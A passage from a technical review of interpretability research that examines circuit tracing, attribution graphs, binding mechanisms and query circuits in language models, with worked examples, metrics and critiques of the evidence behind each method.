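d(C₁, C₂) = 1 − |C₁ ∩ C₂| / |C₁ ∪ C₂|

Two circuits with 150 pairs each, 100 of them shared, contain 200 distinct pairs in total, so their distance is 1 − 100/200 = 0.5. Identical circuits have a distance of 0, and circuits with nothing in common have a distance of 1. Li and Subramani's measure of overlap is one minus this distance. Two circuits that use the same edges but entirely different directions would have a distance of 0 if we compared only edges and 1 if we compared pairs.

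Franco and colleagues generated 3,000 IOI prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. They traced the prompts that each model answered correctly and grouped similar circuits. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into one group for ABBA prompts and one for BABA, and wording made no clear difference within either group. In Pythia 160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed many smaller groups that followed the wording, with little sign of a split by name order. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuits tended to separate by name order, but several groups mixed both name orders and wordings.

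The groups were less distinct when Franco and colleagues compared only which heads and MLP layers took part. In GPT-2 small, ABBA and BABA prompts therefore use many of the same components but pass different information between them. The clearest example is head 9.9, a name mover in the original IOI circuit, which appears in both groups. The researchers took the most typical circuit from each group and added up the signals that this head receives at the final "to". The two sums had a negative cosine similarity, so they point in partly opposite directions. The inputs to head 5.9 were nearly the same in both circuits.

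A language model wrote a description of each signal. The typical BABA prompt is "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads write a signal at "Kelly" described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the same signal at the final "to" after attending to the repeated "Jack". Head 9.9 matches the two signals, attends to "Kelly" and copies the name.

In the typical ABBA prompt, Daniel gives a snack and Justin is the right answer. Justin comes first in the pair, so a "second item" signal would point to Daniel. Head 9.9 instead receives more general signals about parallel or repeated structure. In both prompts, the head also gets help from a "proper noun" signal that several MLP layers write on the recipient's name.

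This fits the finding by Wang and colleagues that position matters more than twice as much as the name itself. It also suggests that GPT-2 small doesn't need to represent anyone as a recipient. On BABA prompts, it is enough to represent a person as "the second of the two people". A circuit averaged over both name orders would include head 9.9 and assign it one role, without showing that the head performs this role in two ways.

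The descriptions need some caution. Franco and colleagues print ten of the passages that best match the signal from head 8.6 to head 9.9. Nearly all are computer code or mathematical notation, with "a2" following "a1", for example, or "y" following "x", so extending the description to Jack and Kelly is an inference, though a reasonable one. The published diagrams are also simplified, because the researchers selected the main paths by hand, with help from Claude, and show one prompt per group.

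### The same heads in four languages

Franco and colleagues repeated the experiment with 800 prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. In mGPT, a multilingual model, most of the same heads and MLP layers were active in every language. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, though the Spanish and Portuguese circuits mixed more than the others. The model therefore seems to use some signals across languages and others in only one. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuits grouped by language but not by name order, as one might expect from the English results.

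The average distance between two languages' circuits also correlated with two linguistic measures of how different the languages are. In mGPT the correlation was 0.83 for syntax and 0.88 for ancestry, and in Gemma 0.80 and 0.84. But four languages give only six pairs, and three of those involve English, the only non-Romance language. The researchers also tested four other measures, such as geography and sound systems, and found no significant correlation in Gemma. They present the result as suggestive.

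### How much of a trace is readable

To decide whether a description was any good, Franco and colleagues had a language model judge passages that strongly matched the signal, mixed with random ones. They called a signal interpretable if the judge accepted the description significantly more often on the matching passages:

| Model | Signals tested | Interpretable | Judge's median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
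| GPT-2 small | 13,406 | 63% | 0.70 |
| Pythia 160M | 15,316 | 50% | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22,223 | 31% | 0.60 |

For comparison, features from sparse autoencoders had a median accuracy of 0.76 in the work that introduced this way of judging descriptions. Meeting the criterion shows only that a description beats chance, not that it is precise. The share also falls as the models get larger, which is a bad sign for applying the method to current production models, although three models are too few to establish a trend.

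ACC++ takes little compute to run. A trace takes 5 to 10 seconds on an ordinary processor for the smaller models and about a minute on a data-centre GPU for Gemma. Describing and judging the roughly 51,000 signals took about five days.

The method's most serious limitation is that it doesn't trace backwards through MLP layers. If an MLP layer writes a signal that directs a head's attention, the circuit shows the signal but not what caused it. For example, on the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B, Franco and colleagues report that layer 17's MLP writes a signal at the final "is" that leads head 18.5 to attend to "Dallas", and the head then copies "Austin" forward. They name the heads involved, which an ordinary attribution graph leaves out. But their account has no separate Texas step, and the MLP layers are a likely place for it.

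Franco and colleagues also have no principled way to set the threshold, which determines how large the circuits are. Each circuit describes one prompt, but the prompts all come from 15 sentence patterns in which the giver's name repeats. The researchers could explain the groups because they already knew each prompt's name order and wording, but ordinary sentences don't come with these labels. They traced only correct answers, so the circuits can't explain why a model sometimes picks the giver.

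### Binding without a repeated name

In IOI, the model can take a shortcut by looking for the repeated name and avoiding it. The text "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" has no repeated name, so to answer "Who loves pie?", the model has to track who goes with what, which researchers call binding. Studies of binding mostly use constructed prompts and interventions rather than graphs, but they give a good idea of what a graph of role assignment would need to show.

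Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, distinguish three signals that could lead a model to the right word. They use two texts. In the original, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the other, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copy the residual stream at the last token of the other text into the run on the original, just before the model retrieves its answer. Each type of signal then predicts a different answer:

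| Signal | What the copied stream carries | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair in the list | Jam |
| Lexical | The word in the question, "Ann" | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the answer, "pie" | Pie |

A reflexive signal solves a problem that arises because tokens can't attend to later tokens. When the model processes "Tim loves tea", it can store information about Tim at "tea", but not information about tea at "Tim". To answer who loves tea, the model therefore can't search for a "Tim" that carries a "tea" label. It has to identify Tim in some earlier step and then use a pointer to him.

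To rule out that the copied stream contained the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the other text so that Ann loved cod, which the original text never mentions. The model didn't answer "cod", but it did when they copied the stream from one layer later. The stream at the earlier layer therefore contained a pointer, which had nothing to refer to in the original text.

All three signals appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The positional signal worked well at the beginning and end of a list of 20 groups but was blurred in the middle, where it alone accounted for only about 20% of the model's answers. Of the other two signals, models relied mainly on the reflexive one when the question asked for the first entity in a group and on the lexical one when it asked for the last. Models may therefore use different mechanisms to answer who acted and what they acted on,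 even when the text is the same.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarise the mixture as a formula for the logit of the entity in group i:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the three signals point to. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and each square bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. In Gemma 2 2B, the formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's, where 1 means identical. A formula that used only an exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for guessing all groups equally. However, the formula was fitted and tested on averages over 150 interventions for each combination of groups, so it describes typical behaviour better than it describes behaviour on any one prompt.

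They also inserted filler sentences between the groups. The mixture changed little at first, but with about 10,000 tokens of filler the lexical signal weakened and the positional signal blurred. The filler contained no entities for the model to track, so the test text was still very different from a novel.

### Information that is present but not used

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) examine what a model stores about one character while it reads about the next. They gave Qwen3 32B lists of eight characters and trained classifiers to read each character's trait from the residual stream. When Alice came just before Bob, the classifiers could recover both characters' traits at the words describing Bob. The model encodes the two traits in nearly unrelated directions, which Bogdan and Lindsey call the current-entity and prior-entity slots.

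The model uses these slots for different purposes. Suppose Alice is tall and Bob, who follows her, is cool. Bogdan and Lindsey found that changing the information about Alice stored at Bob's words affected the answer to "Who came after Alice?". The change had almost no effect on whether the model reported that someone in the list was tall, or on which name it gave for the tall character. For those questions, only the information at Alice's own words mattered.

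This may explain why many models fail on text such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Both people and both actions attach to the same word, "food", so the model has to keep two sets of roles apart at one position. Qwen3 32B was barely better than chance at identifying who did what, and several much larger open models often got it wrong. Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro also mostly succeeded on the harder version, but outside researchers can't inspect their activations to find out how.

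In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied texts in which each entity has several relations, such as a table and a brush that were each made in one country and designed in another. They numbered the entities and relations in the order the text introduces them. The country where the brush was designed belongs in cell (2, 2), because the brush is the second entity and "designed in" is the second relation. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, they could predict both numbers from the residual stream at the word for the country, using only two to five directions. Plotted along the two main directions, the words form a rough grid.

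Dai and colleagues also showed that the models use the grid. When they shifted the relation number by one partway through the computation, the original answer's logit fell and the logit of the answer in the neighbouring cell rose. Disturbing the stream along the grid's directions reduced accuracy, while disturbing it along random directions had little effect. The grid's position varies by subject, so directions learned on one subject worked poorly on some others until the researchers corrected for the average difference. They did not trace how the model builds the grid or identify a circuit of heads that reads it. Their texts were synthetic, and on a dataset of real documents the signal appeared only in passages that resembled the training examples.

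### Which of these signals a graph could detect

Judging from how the methods work, a standard graph would miss most of these mechanisms, while the two ways of explaining attention would each catch some of them:

| Signal | Standard graph | Graph with QK attribution | ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | No | If some features represent order | Yes |
| Lexical | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reflexive | No | Yes, but easy to mistake for the answer | Yes, with the same risk |
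| Prior-entity slot | When an MLP layer uses it | Yes | When a head uses it |
| Grid of cells | No | One cell at a time | One cell at a time |

The lexical signal is the easiest case because it resembles the match between "Mary" and "the token after Mary" that Kamath and colleagues found. The "second item" signal in GPT-2 small is probably a simple positional signal. In larger models, rotary embeddings shouldn't hide the positional signal that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe, because they transferred it by copying the residual stream. But a signal that means "somewhere around the tenth group" may be spread over many weak features or end up in the error terms.

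A reflexive pointer to "pie" would probably get the label "pie". To tell the pointer from the answer itself, a researcher would need a test like the one with cod, which requires a second prompt.

A standard graph could do well only on the prior-entity slot. Bogdan and Lindsey also asked the model whether neighbouring characters had opposite traits. They could make it report a conflict by changing the prior-entity information that the MLP layers read at the second character's words, but not by changing what attention heads read there. A transcoder graph could show this step as two features at one position activating a third.

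A feature for "the previous character is tall" fires on words about someone else, and Bogdan and Lindsey warn that automatic labels for such features may be wrong. In a graph of role assignment, that mistake would attach a property to the wrong person.

A single graph cannot show the whole grid. On a prompt about where the brush was designed, a graph might show features for the second entity and the second relation, and a researcher could check that both affect the answer. But one prompt with one question gives only one point on the grid, which Dai and colleagues found by comparing many words in many texts.

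## How much of ordinary text the graphs explain

Most of the graphs described so far explain prompts written to bring out a particular mechanism. In ordinary text, the model may predict the next word from several weak cues, and nobody knows beforehand what the explanation should look like. The main evidence on how well graphs explain such text comes from 260 passages from the Pile and 1,000 Wikipedia snippets.

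### Passages from the Pile

The Pile is a large public collection of text for training language models. Ameisen and colleagues took short sequences from it, leaving out the books, and graphed how their 18-layer model predicts the next token. They stopped at 260 because graphs are expensive to compute. Their examples include:

| End of the passage | Next word |
|---|---|
| "the optical fiber 104 is optically" | coupled |
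| "You got to go." "Goodbye." "Good | luck |
| "to stay and work in her lab over the" | summer |
| "This method comprises administering an" | effective |

Ameisen and colleagues kept only words that the model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so these words are not a random sample. Excluding the model's errors probably makes the test easier, which partly offsets the exclusion of easy words. It also means the results can't show how well graphs explain a model's mistakes.

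The 50% match mentioned earlier between the largest replacement model and the original was measured on these words. The original was right on all of them, so the replacement model was also right 50% of the time. Some of the misses may be near ties. If the original gives "coupled" a probability of 40% and "connected" 35%, a small error can reverse their order. The 50% figure doesn't apply to the graphs, since the local replacement model matches the original on every passage.

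Ameisen and colleagues plot the average completeness and replacement scores for the Pile passages but don't state the numbers. They report that switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders gave the largest improvement, and that adding features also helped a lot, with diminishing returns. They do state scores for "Examiner interviews are available via", but that prompt comes from a list they used while developing the method, so its scores aren't averages for natural text.

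### How often a graph gives insight

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. They chose those prompts themselves, so the share for arbitrary sentences could well be lower. They write that even in the successful cases, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

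The published case studies all come from successful attempts. Lindsey and colleagues call them a biased sample, shaped by the limitations of their tools. To illustrate how large the bias could be, suppose a team tries 100 prompts. On 40, the model mainly turns one concept into another, such as Dallas into Texas, and on the other 60, most of the computation goes into choosing where to attend.

| What the model mainly does | Prompts tried | Graphs that give insight |
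|---|---|---|
| Turns one concept into another | 40 | 20 |
| Chooses where to attend | 60 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 25 |

The team succeeds on a quarter of its prompts, and 80% of the cases it can publish show chains of concepts. The model uses such chains on only 40% of the prompts, but a reader of the published cases might conclude that it usually does.

Lindsey and colleagues tried not to select cases by whether the intervention experiments worked. They settled on labels and groups before measuring the interventions' effects, and tried to run the experiments only after choosing a case. But these precautions can't correct for the prompts that never gave a readable graph.

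It can also be unclear why a graph fails to show a mechanism. In one case study, Claude 3.5 Haiku writes the second line of a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active at the line break, before the second line begins. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or it may have planned words for which the CLT had no features.

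### A search through 1,000 Wikipedia snippets

Understanding one graph takes a trained researcher an hour or two, not counting experiments, so reading 1,000 graphs would take at least half a year of full-time work. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* uses language models for most of the reading. Describing and grouping the features of a heavily pruned graph costs about five cents.

The researchers collected 1,000 unfinished Wikipedia sentences, each 8 to 15 words long, and included the preceding sentence for half of them. They cut each sentence where Gemma 2 2B's top prediction was the true next word, with a probability of at most 80%. They excluded places where the next word was punctuation, a word fragment or a very common word, or where the grammar called for a very common word. Only a few percent of the candidates passed, including "The Cold War also saw a nuclear arms race between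 the two", which continues with "superpowers". The text is natural, but the researchers picked the places where an explanation was most likely to be interesting.

After one language model had grouped and labelled the features, another rated each graph from 1 to 10 on five criteria:

- The graph contains a necessary concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, or a chain of several steps.
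- The model works on several candidate answers, or uses several routes to one answer, in parallel.
- The main groups represent abstract concepts rather than particular words.
- The mechanism differs from what a knowledgeable person would expect.
- The graph has some other notable structure.

The researchers used the ratings to choose ten graphs to read themselves, and found two interesting. The rating model's instructions illustrate most criteria with findings from Lindsey and colleagues, such as the Texas step. The search therefore favours mechanisms that resemble those already published.

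One of the two graphs explains why Gemma predicts "Fork" after "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North". The graph contains several groups of features for rivers, although the prompt never mentions water. When the researchers let the model keep writing, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River". They suggest that the river features reflect planning.

The continuation is weak evidence of planning. The river features might only help the model get from "follow the North" to "Fork", much as Texas features help it get from Dallas to Austin. The model could then write "River" because a river usually follows "North Fork of the". The researchers report no intervention on this prompt. Suppressing the river features would show whether "Fork" depends on them, but a further experiment would be needed to show that the model was already preparing to write "River". The evidence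 for planning in the couplet is much better, because changing the features at the line break changed how the line ended.

The second graph is for "Internationally, La Maison en Petits Cubes won the Academy Award for Best", which Gemma continues with "Animated". The most likely next words are all award categories, and the graph has a group of features for each, including animation and documentary. The researchers take this as a sign that the model promotes several continuations in parallel. This is plausible but not very surprising, because a graph normally traces several likely next words and something has to raise the logit of each. They report no intervention here either, so we don't know whether the model used information about the film or only picked a likely category.

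The two graphs out of 1,000 can't be compared as a success rate with the estimate of a quarter, because the researchers read only the ten highly rated graphs and were looking for surprises. A graph that gave a correct but obvious account of "superpowers" would not have counted. Much of ordinary text may have only "boring" explanations, made of the kinds of parts researchers usually leave out of their diagrams.

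### How good the automatic labels are

For most of the 1,000 graphs, the rating model received only labels and short descriptions, so a poor label could hide a good mechanism. The researchers tested their labelling method on 15 graphs that people had already annotated. In one test, a language model received a group's description and had to pick which one of ten described features belonged to the group. In the other, it had to pick which five of ten texts activated features in the group.

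| Groups | Right feature | Right texts |
|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, from the 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, from the 100 most influential features | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The first test is biased towards the automatic groups because the method forms groups by comparing feature descriptions, and the test gives higher scores to groups with similar descriptions. The second test uses the original texts instead, and the automatic and human groups did equally well on it.

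However, good scores don't guarantee useful labels. The researchers also annotated graphs for about 200 addition problems, and only 12 of the 1,885 groups had names that referred to an arithmetic mechanism. Most named a digit or symbol in the problem, or something vague like "year digits". Yet on a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87% on the feature test and 70% on the text test. These tests evidently measure whether a group is coherent, rather than whether it shows how the model got its answer. The search through Wikipedia could have missed mechanisms for the same reason.

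### Circuits for single questions in the original model

In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) find a circuit for a single input among the model's own attention heads and MLP blocks, without a transcoder. They score connections as researchers do for template-averaged circuits, but use only one prompt and its corrupted version.

Some of Wu and Barez's questions come from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as astronomy and professional medicine. These are natural text in that nobody wrote them to study circuits, though their format is much more regular than that of prose. To corrupt a question, Wu and Barez keep the four options but replace the question itself with "Which is the most possible answer?"

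#### A score for one question

The usual faithfulness score divides by the model's gain over the corrupted prompt, which works when that gain is large, as it is on average for IOI. On a single exam question, the gain can be close to zero or even negative, and the score becomes erratic. Wu and Barez instead measure how far the circuit is from the model in either direction:

d = |L(model) − L(circuit)| / |L(model) − L(corrupted)|

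NDF = 1 − min(d, 1)

NDF stands for normalized deviation faithfulness. L is the lead of the right option over the average wrong one, and L(corrupted) is the full model's lead on the corrupted question. An NDF of 1 means that the circuit gives exactly the model's lead. An NDF of 0 means that it misses by at least as much as the corruption changed the lead. They give three examples, with leads measured in probability:

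| Model's lead | Lead on corrupted question | Circuit's lead | Usual score | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

In the first example, the model slightly prefers the wrong options and the circuit prefers the right one. The usual score is 2.15, which looks like a success, but under NDF this is a failure. In the second, the model does better without the question than with it, which reverses the usual scale.

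NDF compares only one number, so a circuit could get the right lead for the wrong reasons. Wu and Barez have some evidence that NDF measures something useful. On 32 prompts where GPT-2 small showed a strong gender bias, they switched off gender-related features in a high-scoring and a low-scoring circuit for each prompt. This reduced the bias by 0.81 logits in the high-scoring circuits and by 0.23 in the low-scoring ones. However, even the larger reduction was only 0.06 in probability, from a starting bias of 0.54.

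#### Choosing the best of ten circuits

Scoring connections on one prompt worked poorly at first. On IOI in GPT-2 small, single-prompt circuits of 1,000 connections recovered less than 50% of the model's performance on their own prompts, while one averaged circuit of the same size recovered about 65% on the whole dataset. On astronomy questions in Llama 3.2 1B, a circuit needed about 100,000 connections, a quarter of the total, to beat a random selection. Wu and Barez blame noisy gradients and scoring connections one at a time, since they may behave differently together.

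They therefore use best-of-N sampling:

1. Have a language model write nine paraphrases of the question.
2. Score all the connections separately on the original and on each paraphrase.
3. Build ten circuits of the same size, one from each set of scores.
4. Run all ten on the original question and keep the one with the highest NDF.

On nine MMLU subjects, the winning circuits had an average NDF of about 0.6 with 5,000 connections, or 1.3% of the total. Without the paraphrases, a circuit needed about 200,000 connections to do as well. In the larger Llama 3 8B, 5,000 connections gave an NDF of about 0.4.

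An NDF of 0.6 is less impressive than it sounds, for two reasons. Random circuits score between 0.1 and 0.2 on these questions, so 0.6 should be compared with that range rather than with zero. Wu and Barez also choose each circuit using the same score they report, measured on the same question. If each circuit had a 10% chance of doing well by luck, at least one of ten would do so 65% of the time. To check for this, they took the best of ten random circuits, and its score stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 connections. Luck alone therefore doesn't explain the result, but it may contribute.

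Averaging the scores over the question and its paraphrases did no better than using the question alone. The improvement came from choosing among several circuits, and the chosen circuit may be one that Wu and Barez found on a paraphrase. For IOI, the "paraphrases" are other IOI prompts, so the circuit chosen for a sentence about Amy and Laura may come from a sentence about two other people.

For one IOI prompt, Wu and Barez compared the averaged circuit with circuits from the prompt and five paraphrases. Each circuit had 500 connections, and 66 connections appeared in all seven. In general, 30% to 50% of the connections in a single-prompt circuit also appeared in the averaged one. This suggests a shared core, but most of each circuit may depend on the prompt or on noise in the scores.

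### What the two kinds of explanation leave out

Query circuits and attribution graphs have different gaps:

| | Attribution graph | Query circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Model it describes | Local replacement model | Original model |
| Parts | Features, many with readable labels | Attention heads and MLP blocks |
| Other prompts needed | None | A corrupted prompt, plus paraphrases for best-of-N |
| Why heads attend where they do | Left out | Shows which earlier parts matter, but not what they convey |
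| Known shortfall | Error nodes | The part of the model's lead that the circuit misses |

How a method treats attention matters a great deal for multiple-choice questions, where a standard graph may show only that a letter was copied. A query circuit can include connections that affect where a head attends, so it may contain the parts of the model that pick out the right option. But knowing that head 5 of layer 9 matters doesn't explain what determines where it attends.

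Wu and Barez tried adding labels from sparse autoencoders, although no available set had a separate autoencoder for each head. They regard the two approaches as complementary and acknowledge that even circuits with hundreds of connections are hard for people to inspect. Their method has no equivalent of the supernodes that condense an attribution graph into a diagram.

Supernodes also leave out much of a graph. On 100 short, deliberately simple questions about capitals, the automatic method in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* put about 60% of the transcoder features into groups and set the rest aside as irrelevant or unclear. It grouped 22% of the neurons in graphs of raw neurons, which were built with software from Arora and colleagues.

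The corrupted prompt also determines what a query circuit can explain. Wu and Barez keep the options and remove the question, so their circuits mainly show how the model relates the question to the options. They point out that an earlier benchmark changed the option labels from letters to numbers, which mostly finds the parts of the model that match labels. Neither kind of circuit fully explains why the model answered "B".

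### Unusual text, long text and open endings

Attribution graphs work worst on text unlike the transcoder's training data. Ameisen and colleagues describe a prompt that asks, in scrambled spelling and random capitals, for a program to steal passwords. The model refuses, and its graph shows refusal features at the start of the reply. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what triggered the refusal. Misspellings and rare names in ordinary text may cause milder versions of this problem.

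Length is a more common obstacle. At Claude 3.5 Haiku's average of about 235 feature nodes per token, the graph for a 1,000-token article would have about 235,000 feature nodes. If researchers compute only the most influential part of such a graph, they have to count the rest as error.

Each graph also explains only one output token, so a 20-token reply needs 20 graphs. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) studies the reasoning that models write before answering. It traces only selected tokens and condenses the results into a small graph for each sentence. Query circuits share this limitation, since Wu and Barez study only questions with one-token answers.

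Much of the evidence comes from short texts. The post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* limits its claims to short factual prompts and excludes long reasoning and adversarial text. The passages from the Pile and Wikipedia were short too, so we can infer little from them about how well graphs would explain a whole article.

Sentences with several plausible endings cause a subtler problem. In the examples listed for the Wikipedia study, Gemma usually gave the right word a probability of only about 30% to 50%. Because pruning weights influence by the probability of each output, it can favour general features over specific ones. Suppose that the Academy Award sentence has three likely endings, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 20%:

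| Feature | Influence on "Animated" (40%) | On "Documentary" (30%) | On "Original" (20%) | Weighted influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the film | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Expects an award category | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.27 |

The general feature ranks higher, although only the feature that recognises the film favours "Animated" over the alternatives. This ranking hides the specific feature within a single prompt, just as averaging over a template can. A researcher can avoid this by explaining the difference between two words' logits, which the circuit-tracer library supports. The researcher then has to choose which word to compare with "Animated", and "Documentary" may give a different explanation from "Original".

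## Testing whether one prompt's mechanism holds on other prompts

Even if Claude 3.5 Haiku used "Texas" as an intermediate step between "Dallas" and "Austin" on one prompt, it may not do so on others. An attribution graph for a second prompt may not show whether the mechanism is the same, because two graphs of the same mechanism can have few features in common. Researchers have therefore also moved features from one prompt to another and calculated connections that don't depend on any prompt.

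### Four claims of increasing strength

"The Texas step generalises" could mean several things:

| Claim | Example of a new prompt | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The step survives rewording | "Dallas is in a state whose capital is" | Texas features influence the answer on several rewordings, and suppressing them has the same effect each time |
| It works for other entities | "Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is" | Features for each city's own state play the same part, over a broad sample of cities |
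| It works in other sentence forms | A question in French, or a table of cities and capitals | The step appears although the words and their positions no longer line up |
| It operates in unrelated natural text | A news story about a Dallas lawyer driving to the state capitol | A sample of texts that nobody chose by looking at the features, with interventions on some of them |

The claims get more ambitious down the table, but not in a strict order, because a mechanism can hold under one kind of change and not another. For example, the IOI circuits in GPT-2 small hardly changed with wording but did change with name order.

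The number of prompts tested also matters. If a mechanism operated on only 86% of prompts of a given kind, a random sample of 20 would contain no failures about 5% of the time. Twenty successes therefore can't rule out a failure rate of 14%, and by the same standard one success can't rule out a failure rate of 95%. These calculations apply only to random samples, which most published case studies don't use.

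How many features carry over to other prompts also depends on the criterion. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and put 27 features into groups that they considered multilingual. Of these, 20 (74%) were active on all three prompts, but only 10 (37%) influenced the answer strongly enough to survive pruning in all three graphs. Some of the missing features may have fallen just below the pruning threshold. CIRCUS could check this for any one graph, but it compares pruning settings, not prompts.

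The best evidence comes from interventions. If suppressing a group of features has the same effect on ten prompts, the model probably uses the group in a similar way on all ten, even if the features in it differ somewhat from prompt to prompt.

### The matching problem

To compare two graphs, researchers have to decide which features in one correspond to which in the other. The simplest method is to count identical features, but this can miss a shared mechanism completely. Haiku said "during" on all the "during" prompts that Ameisen and colleagues wrote, but no single feature was active on all of them. Counting identical features would therefore suggest that Haiku has no general way of saying the word.

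A related problem is feature absorption, where a general feature doesn't activate on some cases it should cover because a more specific feature represents them instead. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. Someone who found this feature on a prompt about Dallas would see no activation on a prompt about New York, and might wrongly conclude that the model handles New York differently.

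Suppose that the important features on one prompt are {a1, a2, b1} and on another {a3, b1, b2}, where the a's all stand for Texas and the b's all promote the name of a capital. The two prompts share one feature out of five, so their Jaccard distance is

1 − 1/5 = 0.8

If we replace each feature with its group, both prompts have the set {a, b} and the distance is 0. The two graphs therefore look identical when we compare groups, although they look almost unrelated when we compare features.

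Grouping can also create false agreement. For example, a3 might respond to cowboys, but an analyst who expected to find Texas on the second prompt might put it in the Texas group. Broad groups can also match by chance. If groups a and b each appear in 90% of all graphs, two unrelated graphs will both contain both groups about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Researchers can guard against these errors by fixing the groups before they look at the second prompt and measuring how often unrelated prompts match.

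Comparing only the shapes of the graphs avoids the need to match features between them. Network motif analysis, a technique from biology, counts small wiring patterns, such as one node that affects another both directly and through a third. The Dallas graph contains this pattern, because the "Dallas" features act on the "say Austin" features both directly and through the "Texas" features. But the pattern arises easily in any network where early layers feed many later ones, so two graphs could have very similar shapes and no mechanism in common.

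### Rewording the same fact

The least ambitious claim has surprisingly little direct evidence behind it. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, describe a way of testing it, which pools each feature's score over m different wordings of a fact. Token positions differ between wordings, so they first add up a feature's scores at all positions in a prompt, then divide by the median score for that prompt. They also discard any feature that moves in opposite directions on different wordings. The pooled score is a power mean:

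pooled(i) = ( (1/m) · Σₚ Φᵢ(p)^ρ )^(1/ρ)

where Φᵢ(p) is feature i's score on wording p. The exponent ρ determines whether the pooled score favours breadth or strength. With four wordings, two features might compare as follows:

| Scores on the four wordings | ρ = 1/2 | ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 2 |

An ordinary average would give both features a score of 1. An exponent of 1/2 ranks the feature that appears on every wording higher, while an exponent of 2 favors the feature that is very strong on one wording. The lower exponent would therefore suit a search for mechanisms that survive rewording. Pooling still requires the same feature to recur, so a mechanism that uses a1 on one wording and a2 on the next would score poorly.

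Friedman and Song released this tool without evaluating it. Their experiments instead compare graphs of the same prompt before and after an edit to the model's weights. In their main example, they edit Gemma 2 2B so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris, and build both graphs with the same CLT. Features that disappear after the edit may represent knowledge about Paris, and features that appear may represent knowledge about Rome.

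Across 500 such edits, an average of 94.4% of the nodes in the edited graph appeared to be new. To filter out irrelevant changes, Friedman and Song used control prompts about other subjects, which the edit should not have affected. They kept only nodes whose change in activation exceeded 99% of the changes on the control prompts. This reduced the share of new nodes to 14.0%, and the share of nodes that had disappeared from 27.2% to 3.2%. Most of the apparent difference between two graphs can therefore be noise, so comparing graphs of two prompts without a control can mislead.

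They then tested the top 5% of nodes on each side by intervening on the unedited model, using 24 edits and no filter. The nodes associated with the new answer raised its logit by 9.98 relative to the average logit, while the same number of the most influential nodes raised it by 5.90. The two selections did about equally well at lowering the old answer (42.4 and 41.3).

A feature that recurs on many prompts may come from the experimenter's procedure rather than from a mechanism of the model. Friedman and Song counted how often each top feature recurred over 25 edits. A layer 18 feature that promotes French words was a top feature for four edits, all about French facts. A layer 7 feature recurred in 12 edits on unrelated subjects, and its text samples made no sense. In their main example, it was active at the position and within the layers where the editing method writes its changes, so they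 suspect it tracks the edit itself.

The edit also made the CLT less accurate, so the method is least reliable on the prompts it is meant to explain. The replacement score fell by about 0.3 on the edited fact and on rewordings of it, but hardly changed on prompts about other facts.

### Moving features between entities

There is much more evidence for other entities. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) is the largest follow-up to the swap of Texas for California features in Haiku, with 44,596 intervention runs on 2,762 pairs of entities in Gemma 2 2B. It used four kinds of two-step question: the capital of the state containing a city, the author of a book a character appears in, the founder of the company that makes a product, and the first name of a painting's painter.

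The researchers had to group the features before swapping anything. A language model writes roughly five short sentences related to the original prompt, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin", and they record where each feature is active in them. One feature is active on "is" in the Dallas prompt, which could mean that it responds to that word or that it promotes the next word. In the related sentences it is active on several function words, most strongly on "the" just before "capital", so the method labels it as promoting the word "capital".

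Fixed rules assign each feature one of four roles: responding to one particular word, responding to several related words, being active diffusely across the sentence, or promoting a word that follows. Features with the same role and name form a group. Because the rules are explicit, another researcher can check why a feature is in a given group, although Birardi and Paulo chose the thresholds by trial and error on a few graphs.

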